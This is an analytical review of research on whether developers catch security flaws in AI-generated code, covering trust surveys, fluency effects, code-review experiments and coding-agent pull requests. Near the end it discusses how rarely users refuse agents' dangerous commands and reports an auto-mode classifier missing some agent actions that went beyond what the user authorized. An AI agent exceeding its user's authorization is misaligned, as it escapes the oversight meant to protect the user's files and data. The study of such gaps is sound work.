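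A Leiden University survey also found caution. Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya (2025), in *My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI*, collected 105 responses between May and July 2024, about half of them from people who don't consider themselves professional developers. Only about a quarter of respondents were confident in code written by AI, 61% said they were more cautious about releasing it than about releasing their own code, and 44% said they spent more time on security reviews. The paper's title overstates its results, since only 24% of respondents rated their skill at writing secure code lower with AI tools than without them, while 20% rated it higher and 56% saw no change.

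In a Sonar poll that news outlets reported in January 2026, 96% of developers said they did not fully trust AI code, but only 48% said they always checked it. If both figures cover the same people, at least 48% neither fully trust the code nor always check it. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits from worry about AI code.

The poll result is less alarming than it sounds because its categories are broad. Someone who thinks an assistant is right 95% of the time doesn't fully trust it, and someone who checks everything except trivial changes doesn't always check. The poll shows that many developers sometimes take a risk they know about, but not that they take it on code where security matters.

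The gap between trust and behaviour is clearer in the work of Oh and colleagues, who also surveyed 238 people, mostly students. Only 12.2% said they often trusted code from tools that generate it from a description, and nobody said "always". For completion tools, 50.8% said "often" or "always". Yet the developers in the experiment accepted far more flaws from the generation tool than from the completion tool. It would clearly be unwise to predict acceptance from stated trust, even though the two groups were different people and the generation tool gave developers many more chances to accept a flaw. Only three of the 238 respondents mentioned security as a reason for trusting or distrusting the tools, while most respondents were thinking about whether the code would work.

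### Bias or a reasonable saving of effort

Nobody can check everything, and a developer who studied every suggestion as if it were hostile would lose much of the time that the assistant saved. Skipping a check is a mistake only if the check was worth its cost, which it is when

p × h × L > t

where p is the chance that the suggestion is flawed, h is the chance that the check would catch the flaw, L is the cost of a flaw that gets through, and t is the time the check takes.

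If a check takes five minutes and catches 60% of flaws, and an accepted flaw adds ten hours of work on average, then checking saves time overall when more than about 1.4% of the suggestions checked are flawed. Models produce flawed code at many times that rate on the risky tasks researchers use to test them. Skipping the check is therefore a mistake for password or database code, though it is sensible for code that centres a button on a page.

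Checking suggestions is less worthwhile for a developer who knows little about security. If her checks catch only 5% of flaws, they are worth her time only when more than about 17% of suggestions are flawed, so reading the code more carefully is often a waste of time. The threshold also rises if other people bear most of the harm. If the developer loses only half an hour to a flaw because customers suffer the rest of the harm, a check that catches 60% of flaws is worth her time only when more than 28% of suggestions are flawed. Skipping the check may be rational for her even when it leaves the public worse off.

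The flight simulator experiment offers some evidence of real bias. The students knew that the gauges were always right and were on the same screen. If they had ignored the gauges to save effort for something else, they should have tracked the target better or found the session easier. But the students with the monitor tracked the target no better than those without it, and they found the session just as difficult.

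The evidence from programming is less clear. The developers in the experiment with planted flaws had no reason to think the tool was worse than others they had used, and they received $12 whether or not their code was secure. But one of the tasks was to protect social security numbers, which any professional should recognize as sensitive. Most of the developers ran the code and looked at the output rather than accepting it unread. That seems less like deference to a machine than a habit of checking only whether code works, which developers also had before AI assistants.

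Two changes to that experiment would help separate the explanations. The researchers could mix sound and flawed suggestions, set the rate of flawed ones at random to, say, 2% or 40%, and tell developers the true rate. They could also pay a random half of the developers extra for secure code. Developers who skip checks to save effort should check more when the rate or the payment is higher, while those with a strong automation bias should change little. If developers spent longer checking but caught no more flaws, the problem would be a lack of knowledge, and neither explanation would fit.

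## Whether polished code is trusted more

A developer may still judge a suggestion partly by its appearance. Generated code usually has consistent formatting, descriptive names and comments, and one participant in the Stanford experiment trusted the assistant because "it used library functions". If such features make insecure code seem safe, even developers who don't much trust the assistant could become overconfident. The idea is plausible and draws on a well-known finding in psychology, but nobody seems to have tested it directly on security flaws.

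### Ease of reading and judged truth

People sometimes take processing fluency, or ease of reading, as a sign of truth. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict and the easier ones significantly more often, although the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

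The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement has a larger effect on how true people judge it to be, averaging about 0.49 standard deviations across 70 studies.

In a 2009 review, Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer argued that many kinds of fluency, or ease of processing, influence judgments in similar ways. In *Metacognitive experiences as information* (2020), Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues list legible handwriting, clear fonts and a familiar accent among the sources of this ease. Neat formatting and familiar names could plausibly influence judgments of code in the same way.

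People can also learn to distrust information that is easy to process. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, taught participants to associate fluency with falsehood. They found that the usual association of fluency with truth was easier to reverse when the fluency came from colour contrast than when it came from repetition. Developers might likewise become wary of tidy code, but only if they find out about its flaws.

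Fluency might also make people think less carefully. In four experiments, Alter and colleagues (2007) found that difficulty, such as a degraded font, made people rely less on quick intuition and more on analysis. But in 2015, Andrew Meyer and others pooled the best-known of these experiments with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no benefit from the harder font. Making code less polished is therefore unlikely to make reviewers more careful.

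### What the surface of code reveals

The following two functions behave identically. Both have the flaw from the Stanford directory task, so the path "/safedir/../etc/passwd" gets through.

```python
def f(p):
    if p[:8] == "/safedir":
        return open(p)
```

```python
def open_within_safe_directory(requested_path):
    """Open a file, refusing any path outside /safedir."""
    # Block attempts to escape the permitted directory
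    if not requested_path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(requested_path)
```

The second version's polish could reassure a reviewer who doesn't know what two dots do in a path, and so hide the flaw. But it could help a reviewer who does know to find the flaw, because the comment is a reminder of what to check.

| Surface cue | What a reviewer can learn from it | What remains unknown |
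|---|---|---|
| Tidy names | What each value is meant to be | Whether a value called `safe_path` is safe |
| Comments | What the code is meant to do | Whether it does this when the input is hostile |
| Familiar library | The author didn't invent a cipher or parser | Whether the settings are safe |
| Confident explanation | How the model describes its approach | Whether the description is correct |
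| Clean run | The code works on the inputs tried | What other inputs would do |

A familiar library is probably the most useful of these cues, because experts have usually examined its code and some protections may be on by default. But a program can call a respected library and still use it insecurely, as with the ECB encryption that Oh and colleagues planted. An explanation is weaker evidence, since a model that mistakenly generates an inadequate check will probably also describe it as sufficient.

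How strongly tidiness suggests that code is sound depends on who wrote it. Suppose that 80% of a colleague's sound code is tidy but only 40% of her flawed code is, because rushing makes her code both messier and more prone to mistakes. Tidiness then doubles the odds that her code is sound. If a model's code is tidy 95% of the time whether or not it has a flaw, tidiness is no evidence that the code is sound. These figures are invented, but they show how trusting tidy code could work well with colleagues and still mislead a developer who reviews generated code.

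### How programmers read generated code

Early studies don't support the assumption that generated code is easier to read than human code. In Al Madi's *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (2022), 21 students wrote a Minesweeper game in Python, working for 20 minutes with GitHub Copilot and 20 minutes with a human partner. In the human pairs, the student typed for half the time and advised for the other half. Five programmers who didn't know where the code came from then rated 20 snippets for readability from 0 to 4. The average rating was 2.1 for code from the Copilot sessions, 2.1 for code written while the student advised, and 2.4 for code the student typed. These differences weren't significant.

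*Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with more recent code. Generated and human-written code are broadly comparable in readability but have different readability problems.

Al Madi also tracked the students' eyes, with usable recordings from 15 of them. They looked at each piece of code, such as a name or symbol, for an average of 585 milliseconds in the Copilot sessions, compared with 696 when typing with a partner and 664 when advising one. Some accepted Copilot's suggestions with little or no inspection. The raters found the Copilot code no more readable, so polish probably doesn't explain the shorter looks. Possible reasons include automation bias and the lack of a human partner to talk about the code and draw attention to it. The experiment didn't measure whether the students missed more mistakes with Copilot.

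Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 people from a university three Java programs with bugs that Copilot had introduced. They told half the participants where the code came from. Eleven of the other 14 said afterwards that they hadn't realized a model had written the code.

Eleven of the 28 praised the code's style and readability, and several liked its detailed comments. Others complained about repetition and baffling mistakes, such as Copilot setting the colour of a lion's feathers in a program about zoo animals.

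Participants who knew the code came from Copilot fixed 57.7% of the bugs on average, compared with 44.6% for those who didn't (p = 0.04). They also searched the code more and reported a higher mental workload. Both groups saw the same code, so knowing its origin seems to have prompted more effort. But the bugs were functional, and all participants knew there was something to repair, unlike a developer looking at a suggestion that works.

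### Identical code with an AI label

Researchers can test whether people trust code more because they think a model wrote it by labeling code as AI-written or human-written. In surveys, people report trusting AI-written code less. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 64.9% of 239 practitioners rated their initial trust in AI-written changes lower than their trust in human-written ones.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labelling code as AI-generated changes how people read it. The researchers asked 32 practitioners from 20 organizations to review four short Python files based on human-written code from before October 2021. Each participant saw some segments labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool, while other participants saw the same segments without the label.

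Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 15 seconds (60%) on one of the more complex segments. Their eye movements were about the same length with and without the label, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as equal thoroughness, but many participants believed they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. The label also highlighted the segment and displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced it, which may account for some of the extra time. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt in their review.

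The team planted faults in the files, including a security risk, but didn't score whether anyone found them, so the experiment can't show whether looking longer helped.

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed code revision. They varied whether the revision was correct, whether its label named a human or an AI, and how complex the code was. The label had no statistically supported effect on participants' decisions. In an older experiment, summarized in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 37 students accepted machine-labelled changes slightly less often, but that label referred to an automatic repair tool from before large language models.

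So there is little sign that an AI label makes people more accepting. If anything, it may put them slightly on guard.

Singh and colleagues also found that participants accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. A simple fluency account predicts the reverse, since complex code is harder to read and should arouse more suspicion. The finding and the account are still compatible if the difficulty of spotting mistakes in complex code outweighs any extra suspicion. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that plain-looking code is the most dangerous kind.

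### Comments, explanations and passing checks

*Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) comes closest to testing the effect of polish. Its 173 participants tried to solve a JavaScript puzzle alone, then received a solution from GPT-4, with or without comments, and could use as much of it as they liked. Li and colleagues measured adoption by how closely each participant's final code resembled GPT-4's solution.

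People who received code with comments adopted more of it (p = 0.027), by roughly a third of a standard deviation. The measure of adoption excluded comments, so copying them didn't inflate it. Neither expertise nor attitude to AI code generators predicted adoption. The paper describes the overall model as significant but gives p = 0.46. This is probably a misprint, since the published test statistic corresponds to about 0.046.

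All the solutions were correct, so adopting them was a good decision, and the result doesn't show that comments make people more likely to accept flawed code. The team also generated the two versions with separate prompts instead of deleting the comments from one version, so the code itself may have differed in other ways that made one version easier to adopt.

In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and others, people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. The same could easily happen with code, although a developer can run code and may discover that an explanation is false.

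The evidence on how a clean run affects trust comes only from what reviewers say. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents were less willing to accept AI-written revisions without further explanation than human-written ones, even when both had passed the automatic checks. For changes that tidy code without altering its behaviour, 146 respondents rated the AI revision lower and 21 rated it higher. The AI question always came second and asked specifically about a human explanation, so the real difference is probably smaller. The developers Oh and colleagues observed were much less demanding and mostly submitted code once its output looked right.

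### Polish or missing knowledge

None of these experiments varied only how polished the code looked while keeping the security flaw the same, so the claim that polish causes developers to accept insecure code is unproven. A strong alternative explanation is that many reviewers don't know enough to spot the flaw, however the code looks.

Some of the earlier results fit the rival explanation better. Developers who worked without an AI tool also wrote queries vulnerable to injection and left out hostname checks, so the polish of the assistant's code can't explain those mistakes.

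A proper test would use pairs like the two path functions above, and pairs of sound functions with the same difference in polish. Each reviewer would see only one version of each function and decide whether to accept it. The invented results below show what each explanation predicts. In each pair of numbers, the first is for plain code and the second is for polished code.

| Explanation | Flawed code rejected | Sound code rejected | d′ | c |
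|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish reassures reviewers | 50%, 38% | 20%, 13% | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.7 |
| Polish makes them read less carefully | 50%, 38% | 20%, 20% | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| They can't see the flaw, and looks don't matter | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% | 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| They can't see the flaw, and polish reassures them | 20%, 13% | 20%, 13% | 0, 0 | 0.8, 1.1 |

The first two rows differ only in their results for sound code. If polish only makes reviewers more willing to accept code, c rises while d′ stays the same. If it makes them read less carefully, d′ falls.

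The last row combines missing knowledge with an effect of polish, and may well be the most realistic for unfamiliar kinds of flaw. People tend to rely on how easy something is to read when they have nothing better to go on, and a developer who knows nothing about path tricks has little besides the names and comments to judge the code by.

The experiment would need about 265 independent judgments of flawed code in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rejection rate from 50% to 38%. Researchers could also teach a random half of the reviewers about the flaw beforehand. If missing knowledge is the main problem, the lesson should raise d′ for both versions. If polish still lowered d′ or raised c among the taught reviewers, knowledge alone wouldn't be enough to protect them.

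## Whether expertise helps people catch flaws

If developers accept insecure suggestions because they can't recognize the flaws, those with more expertise should accept fewer. But expertise can mean years of programming, knowledge of security or practice with AI tools, and a developer can have plenty of one and little of the others. The Stanford participant who left the authentication tag out of his encryption code had been programming for 48 years.

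The most direct evidence comes from people reviewing human-written code. It gives a baseline for how many flaws reviewers miss when no assistant is involved.

### Reviewing code that people wrote

In a 2013 experiment, Edmundson and others hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three types: SQL injection, cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery. In the last type, another website makes a signed-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend. No developer found all seven vulnerabilities, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate.

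Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, as would be expected if they differed mainly in how readily they call something a flaw. A high count of flaws found may therefore reflect suspicion rather than expertise.

In 2021, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a change to a Java program that manages employees' holidays. Of these, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The team didn't mention security beforehand. In the version that 80 reviewers saw, the program built a database query by joining strings. The other 66 saw a version in which employees can buy extra days off and the program works out the price like this:

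```java
return numOfDaysToBuy * getVacationPriceMultiplier(employeeLevel) * 10;
```

If the multiplier is 3, five days cost 150. But an employee can also ask for minus five days, which cost −150, so the company owes the employee money.

Both flaws come from trusting the user's input, and both are easy to fix. Yet 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found the injectable query, and only 14 of 66 (21%) found the missing check on the number of days. (The text gives 18% for the second figure, which doesn't match the counts.) Of the reviewers whose code had the missing check, 56% found an ordinary bug that the team had also planted, so lack of effort doesn't explain the difference. SQL injection is a textbook attack, and many reviewers recognized it on sight. The missing check has no famous example, so reviewers would have had to imagine the attack themselves.

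Braz and colleagues then told everyone that the code had a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, and all 13 said they had needed a reminder to think about security. Of the 52 who had missed the other flaw, only 7 found it. These 20 reviewers knew enough to find the flaw but hadn't been looking for it. Another 60 of the 146 reviewers still missed it after the warning, probably because they didn't know what to look for. Eight of those 60 had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

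Besides the type of flaw, two things predicted success in the first review: how often someone had reviewed code in the past year, and how much they said they considered vulnerabilities when writing code. Years of professional programming did not, and neither did security courses or familiarity with vulnerabilities once the statistical model included the other predictors. When tested separately, though, all three measures of security knowledge were associated with finding the SQL injection (p = 0.01 to 0.03). The model had about two dozen predictors and only 66 successful reviewers, too few to separate the effects of overlapping traits, so the lack of a detected effect of training is weak evidence that training doesn't matter.

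### Telling reviewers to look for security

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested the effect of attention more directly by randomly assigning 150 people to review the same Java code with different instructions. The code registers website users and has two flaws. When the database returns an error, the program copies the failed command, including the user's personal details, into a log file. It also hashes passwords with MD5. The team gave 33 reviewers no special instructions and told 41 that it was interested in security issues. It told the other 76 the same and also gave them a checklist, but the checklist made no significant difference.

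The table combines the two experiments. In the first two rows, the right-hand column counts everyone who found the flaw in either of their two reviews. In the last two rows, the columns cover separate groups of people.

| Flaw | Found with no mention of security | Found after a mention of security |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Negative number of days | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
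| Personal details in the log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| MD5 for passwords | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

Braz and colleagues write that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. The detection rate for both flaws combined rose from 12% to 54%, a more than fourfold increase and still a very large effect for a single instruction. The published rates cover only the planted flaws, not false alarms, so some of the increase could come from reviewers being more willing to flag code as vulnerable.

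The only person who found the log problem without the instruction worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs. That person had very specific security knowledge and a habit of looking for this kind of problem.

Reviewers who had been asked to look for security problems also gave different reasons for missing the two flaws. Those who missed the log problem mostly said they had overlooked it, while those who missed MD5 mostly said they lacked the knowledge. One reviewer judged MD5 to be a good choice despite having a checklist. A reviewer who doesn't know that MD5 is unsafe for passwords has no reason to object to it, however carefully they read the code.

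Years of experience was again not a significant predictor, and this time neither was the frequency of code review. Reviewers who said they considered vulnerabilities when coding were more likely to find the log problem. But they answered that question after learning which flaws they had missed, so some may have adjusted their view of their habits.

Outside experiments, reviewers are rarely told to look for security flaws. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers, 105 of whom worked on security-sensitive software. Nine mentioned security when asked what they focus on in code review. After security came up in the survey, 111 said they always consider it.

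### Experience with and without Gemini

In the largest experiment on expertise and AI assistance, Jost and colleagues found no significant difference in security between developers with and without Google's Gemini. They hired 159 developers through the freelancing site Upwork and paid each $60. One group of 53 used no AI, another used the free version of Gemini, and a third used the paid version, Gemini Advanced. Participants believed the study was about how developers work with Flask, the Python web toolkit. The team excluded another 30 people who finished the task but used the wrong tools for their group.

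Participants had two days to build part of a website where users register, sign in, and add or delete links to their other pages. All participants were instructed to pay attention to security. Two researchers independently gave each working submission one point for each of five flaws it avoided.

| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working submissions | 47 of 53 | 41 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
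| Mean security score (0 to 5) | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |

The overall difference between the groups was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.077). The strongest evidence of a benefit was for the paid version over no AI (p = 0.065 after correction for multiple comparisons), and the free and paid versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.68). Participants trusted the two versions about equally to write secure code, at 4.2 and 4.1 out of 7. The clearest benefit was in password storage, where a simple test of Gemini users against the rest gives p of about 0.01. This was the largest of five differences, so it is the most likely to be exaggerated.

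The team measured programming experience as self-reported years, which averaged 6.5 and ranged from 1 to 40. Participants with more experience tended to write more secure code. The size of the effect is unclear because each additional standard deviation of experience, about five years, multiplied the odds of avoiding a flaw by 1.43 according to the text but 1.23 according to the results table. Both estimates are statistically significant but small. The average participant avoided two of the five flaws, and another five years of experience would raise that number by between 0.25 and just under 0.5.

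The estimates from Jost and colleagues don't really support their conclusion that Gemini can't fully substitute for programming experience. The paid version multiplied the odds by 1.54, about as much as ten more years of experience would. The tool's effect is less certain than that of experience, but nothing suggests that it is smaller. Their statistical model also didn't include a test of whether Gemini helped inexperienced developers more or less than experienced ones, which the question of substitution depends on.

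Security experience was recorded as yes or no, and a single course, a certificate, a job in security or a hobby each counted as yes. People with security experience scored slightly lower on average (1.95 compared with 2.20), but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.058 in the text, 0.15 in the table). Without AI, the two groups scored almost exactly the same. With the paid version of Gemini, the 19 people without security experience averaged 2.68 and the 31 with it averaged 2.00, but these groups are small, and the team seems to have noticed the pattern after seeing the results.

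Jost and colleagues suggest that people with security experience may have been overconfident and paid less attention. This could be true, but security experience is a broad measure and may be a poor indicator of what someone knows. Participants' ratings of their own skill at secure development didn't predict secure code either.

Participants also rated how secure their finished solution was, which adds a fourth set of ratings to those from the three experiments compared earlier. The averages were 5.2 without AI, 5.4 with the free version and 5.5 with the paid one, on a scale that appears to run to 7. These differences are small, and Jost and colleagues report no significance test for the ratings. Every group was fairly confident in its code, which had about three of the five flaws on average.

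The experiment measured how secure people's code was, not whether they caught flaws in suggestions. An experienced developer might have scored well by rejecting bad code or by writing the sensitive parts without asking Gemini. Eleven Gemini users described checking its output against their own knowledge, which fits the first explanation. Experience can also lead people to reject good code. One participant was sure that database placeholders are written `%s` and replaced Gemini's question mark, then discovered that Gemini had been right. He had probably learned the rule from one of the database libraries that do use `%s`.

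### Practice with AI tools

Nobody seems to have tested whether long practice with AI assistants makes people better at catching insecure suggestions. Bappy and colleagues came closest by comparing engineers from before and after the spread of AI tools, but their study was too small to settle the question. The engineer who immediately saw that anyone could edit anyone's profile had about a year and a half of professional experience, while more senior engineers missed the problem. The engineers thought security knowledge mattered most, and one said he kept his up by reading blogs and entering hacking competitions.

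Practice alone may not help much. People improve at a judgment when they find out whether they were right, and developers learn at once whether a suggestion runs but seldom whether it is safe. In the Gemini experiment, 17 participants said they trusted its suggestions because they mostly worked, and 26 said they mistrusted it because some suggestions hadn't. A long-time user could therefore get very good at predicting when an assistant will produce broken code while learning almost nothing about when its code will be unsafe.

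In *Insecure by design?* (2026), a briefing paper for the journal *Computers & Security*, Glas, Nirschl and colleagues argue that inexperienced programmers are at particular risk because they treat working code as good enough. They base this claim on other people's studies. They also cite interviews by Klemmer and colleagues as showing that developers were worse at catching flaws than they believed, but those interviews didn't test this.

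The hints from the earlier experiments are about security knowledge rather than practice. People with security experience copied less on two of the Stanford tasks, and the two professional Java developers who brought up security unprompted were highly familiar with it. But both results could reflect more attention to security flaws rather than a better ability to spot them.

### Knowing and looking

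These results are easier to reconcile if catching a flaw takes two steps:

P(caught) = P(looks for security) × P(recognizes the flaw | looks)

Suppose that 10% of reviewers look for security problems and half of those who look recognize a certain flaw, so 5% of all reviewers catch it. A course that raises recognition from 50% to 80% raises the catch rate only to 8%. That increase would be too small to detect in an experiment with a few dozen people, so the training would seem not to work. An instruction that makes everyone look raises the catch rate to 50% without the course and to 80% with it. In signal detection terms, the course raises reviewers' potential d′, but their measured d′ stays low because most of them never use what they learned.

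The formula is too simple for flaws that people notice in passing. If the instruction in the 2022 experiment made everyone look for security problems, the log results imply that about 7% of the other reviewers were also looking (3% divided by 46%), while the MD5 results imply 35% (21% divided by 61%). Both estimates can't be right, because they describe the same group. More likely, some reviewers recognized the name MD5 without looking for anything, whereas they had to ask where the data goes to see the log problem.

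Security knowledge therefore probably helps, but only with the flaws it covers and mostly when something prompts the developer to use it. Years of programming are a poor measure of it, since a person can build websites for a decade without learning how request forgery works. In the Gemini experiment, only 4 of the 159 participants reported doing anything to prevent request forgery.

Years of experience mattered with Gemini but not in the review experiments, perhaps because writing secure code and finding flaws in someone else's code take different skills. A difference in attention doesn't explain the results, because Jost and colleagues told everyone to think about security, and experience didn't help even those reviewers in the 2022 experiment who were told the same. Experiments on writing code also disagree. According to Jost and colleagues, an earlier experiment with 307 GitHub users found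 that more experienced people wrote more secure code, while one on password storage found no effect of years of Java experience.

### What a second reviewer adds

Many teams have two people check a change, hoping one will notice what the other missed. This helps less when both tend to miss the same flaws. If each reviewer misses a flaw with probability m, and their misses are independent, both miss it with probability m². If they always miss the same flaws, that probability rises to m, and the second reviewer adds nothing.

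| Flaw | One reviewer finds it | Two reviewers, independent misses | Two reviewers, same misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log problem, no instruction | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| MD5, no instruction | 21% | 38% | 21% |
| Log problem, told to look for security | 46% | 71% | 46% |
| MD5, told to look for security | 61% | 85% | 61% |
| SQL injection, no mention of security | 65% | 88% | 65% |

Asking one reviewer to look for flaws helps more than adding a second reviewer. Without that instruction, it would take about 20 independent reviewers to match one instructed reviewer on the log problem, and about four on MD5.

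Real pairs fall somewhere between the last two columns. If r is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical), the second reviewer raises the chance of finding the flaw by

(1 − r) × m × (1 − m)

For MD5 with the instruction, the chance that one reviewer misses the flaw (m) is 0.39. A second reviewer raises the chance of catching it by 24 percentage points if the correlation between their misses (r) is 0, and by 12 if r is 0.5. The gain is largest when each reviewer alone finds about half of the flaws. If each reviewer usually misses a flaw, it mostly goes undetected even when their misses are independent.

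Reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, partly because some flaws are hard for nearly everyone to find. Across the two experiments, a reviewer whose instructions don't mention security finds an average of 28% of the four flaws. If every flaw were equally hard to find, two such reviewers working independently would together find 48%. Calculating from each flaw's own detection rate gives 42%, because both reviewers often find the SQL injection. Colleagues who learned from the same courses, or who each assume that the other has checked, will miss more of the same flaws. In the flight simulator experiments described earlier, pairs did no better than people working alone.

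Records from the Chromium browser project suggest that an extra reviewer's security experience matters. Andrew Meneely and others analysed 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to have a vulnerability, even after allowing for file size. Risky files probably attract more reviewers, so this doesn't mean that the reviewers did harm. But files were less likely to have a vulnerability if their reviewers had previously worked on reviews of security fixes. A second reviewer with that background may also have a lower r, because she knows about flaws that the first reviewer doesn't.

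Adding a reviewer also increases false alarms if either person can block a change. Ana rejects 60% of flawed code and 20% of sound code. Two reviewers like her would together reject 84% of flawed code and 36% of sound code if their decisions were independent. The pair's d′ is about 1.35, compared with 1.1 for Ana alone, while c falls from 0.3 to −0.3. The team becomes slightly better at telling flawed code from sound code but much more cautious, so it has to spend more time on sound code.

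## Accepting whole changes written by coding agents

When a coding agent writes a change, the developer who asked for it often becomes its first reviewer instead of its author. The agent usually opens a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into the project's main code, and the developer makes one decision about the whole pull request. Before that, she may also have to approve commands for the agent to run on her computer.

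*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five agents with 4,027 by people, all from public GitHub projects between December 2024 and July 2025. The median pull request changed 52 lines for people, between 61 and 96 lines for four of the agents, and 495 lines for Claude Code.

Longer changes are more likely to contain security flaws, and those flaws are harder to find. Suppose a change has 20 places where a security mistake is possible, and the agent gets each one wrong 3% of the time. About 46% of such changes will have at least one flaw. If the reviewer reads half of the code and recognizes 60% of the flaws in that half, she catches any given flaw 30% of the time. In a change with three flaws, she would find at least one 66% of the time but all three only 3% of the time. If she finds only one, she may well send the change back, see the agent fix that flaw,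 and then merge the change with the other two still in it.

### One change from request to release

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to let customers download their invoices. The agent changes nine files, and one of them now has this function:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>.pdf")
@login_required
def download_invoice(invoice_id):
    invoice = db.get_invoice(invoice_id)
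    return render_pdf(invoice)
```

The second line checks that the visitor has signed in, but the function also needs to check that the invoice belongs to them. Without that check, a customer who downloads invoice 1041 can change the number in the address to 1042 and read another customer's invoice.

| Step | What a person may look at | Chance of catching the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Her own description of the task | She could specify that customers may see only their own invoices |
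| Plan | The agent's summary of what it will do | Fair, if the plan covers who may open an invoice |
| Commands | Each command, unless approval is automatic | Almost none, since they install a PDF library and run tests |
| Edits | Each edit, unless approval is automatic | Some, if she reads this file closely |
| Tests | A report that everything passed | None, unless a test signs in as the wrong customer |
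| Pull request | A description and the changed lines in nine files | The best chance, but the missing check isn't among the lines |
| After release | Complaints and bug reports | Depends on somebody trying another number |

A developer who has approved forty commands may feel that she supervised the change closely, although none of those commands displayed the function.

### Approving the agent's commands

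Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, has published the most detailed figures on command approvals. Claude Code originally asked by default before running a command or modifying a file, and users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% and reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give the agent more freedom.

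Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate could be reasonable. To test whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic had an outside vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

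Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so their d′ can't be calculated. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which users refuse prompts in general, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their c about 1.5. Ben, the most willing of the three invented reviewers to accept code, had a c of 0.8. On this assumption, the testers had some ability to recognize danger but approved nearly everything. They worked in a test environment where a mistake couldn't hurt them, and people may be more careful with their own files.

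In auto mode, a model judges the commands in place of the user. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic, which had an interest in this result, made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from August 2026. In an earlier test by the company, the system missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

These figures cover commands that could delete files or leak data, and they don't show how often anyone catches insecure code. Anthropic explains that auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without checking them, because the developer can review them later in the project's record of changes. Auto mode therefore wouldn't check the invoice function, and whoever reviews the pull request would have to catch it.

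People reject plans more often, at a rate of 39%. They may want a different feature or a smaller change, so these rejections aren't evidence that they are thinking about security.

### Less human review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and by the end of the study period the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

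The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The total number of pull requests also grew to 3.1 times the baseline, so the absolute numbers changed even more. The table shows these numbers for every 100 pull requests at the start, assuming that the shares and totals cover the same periods.

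| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

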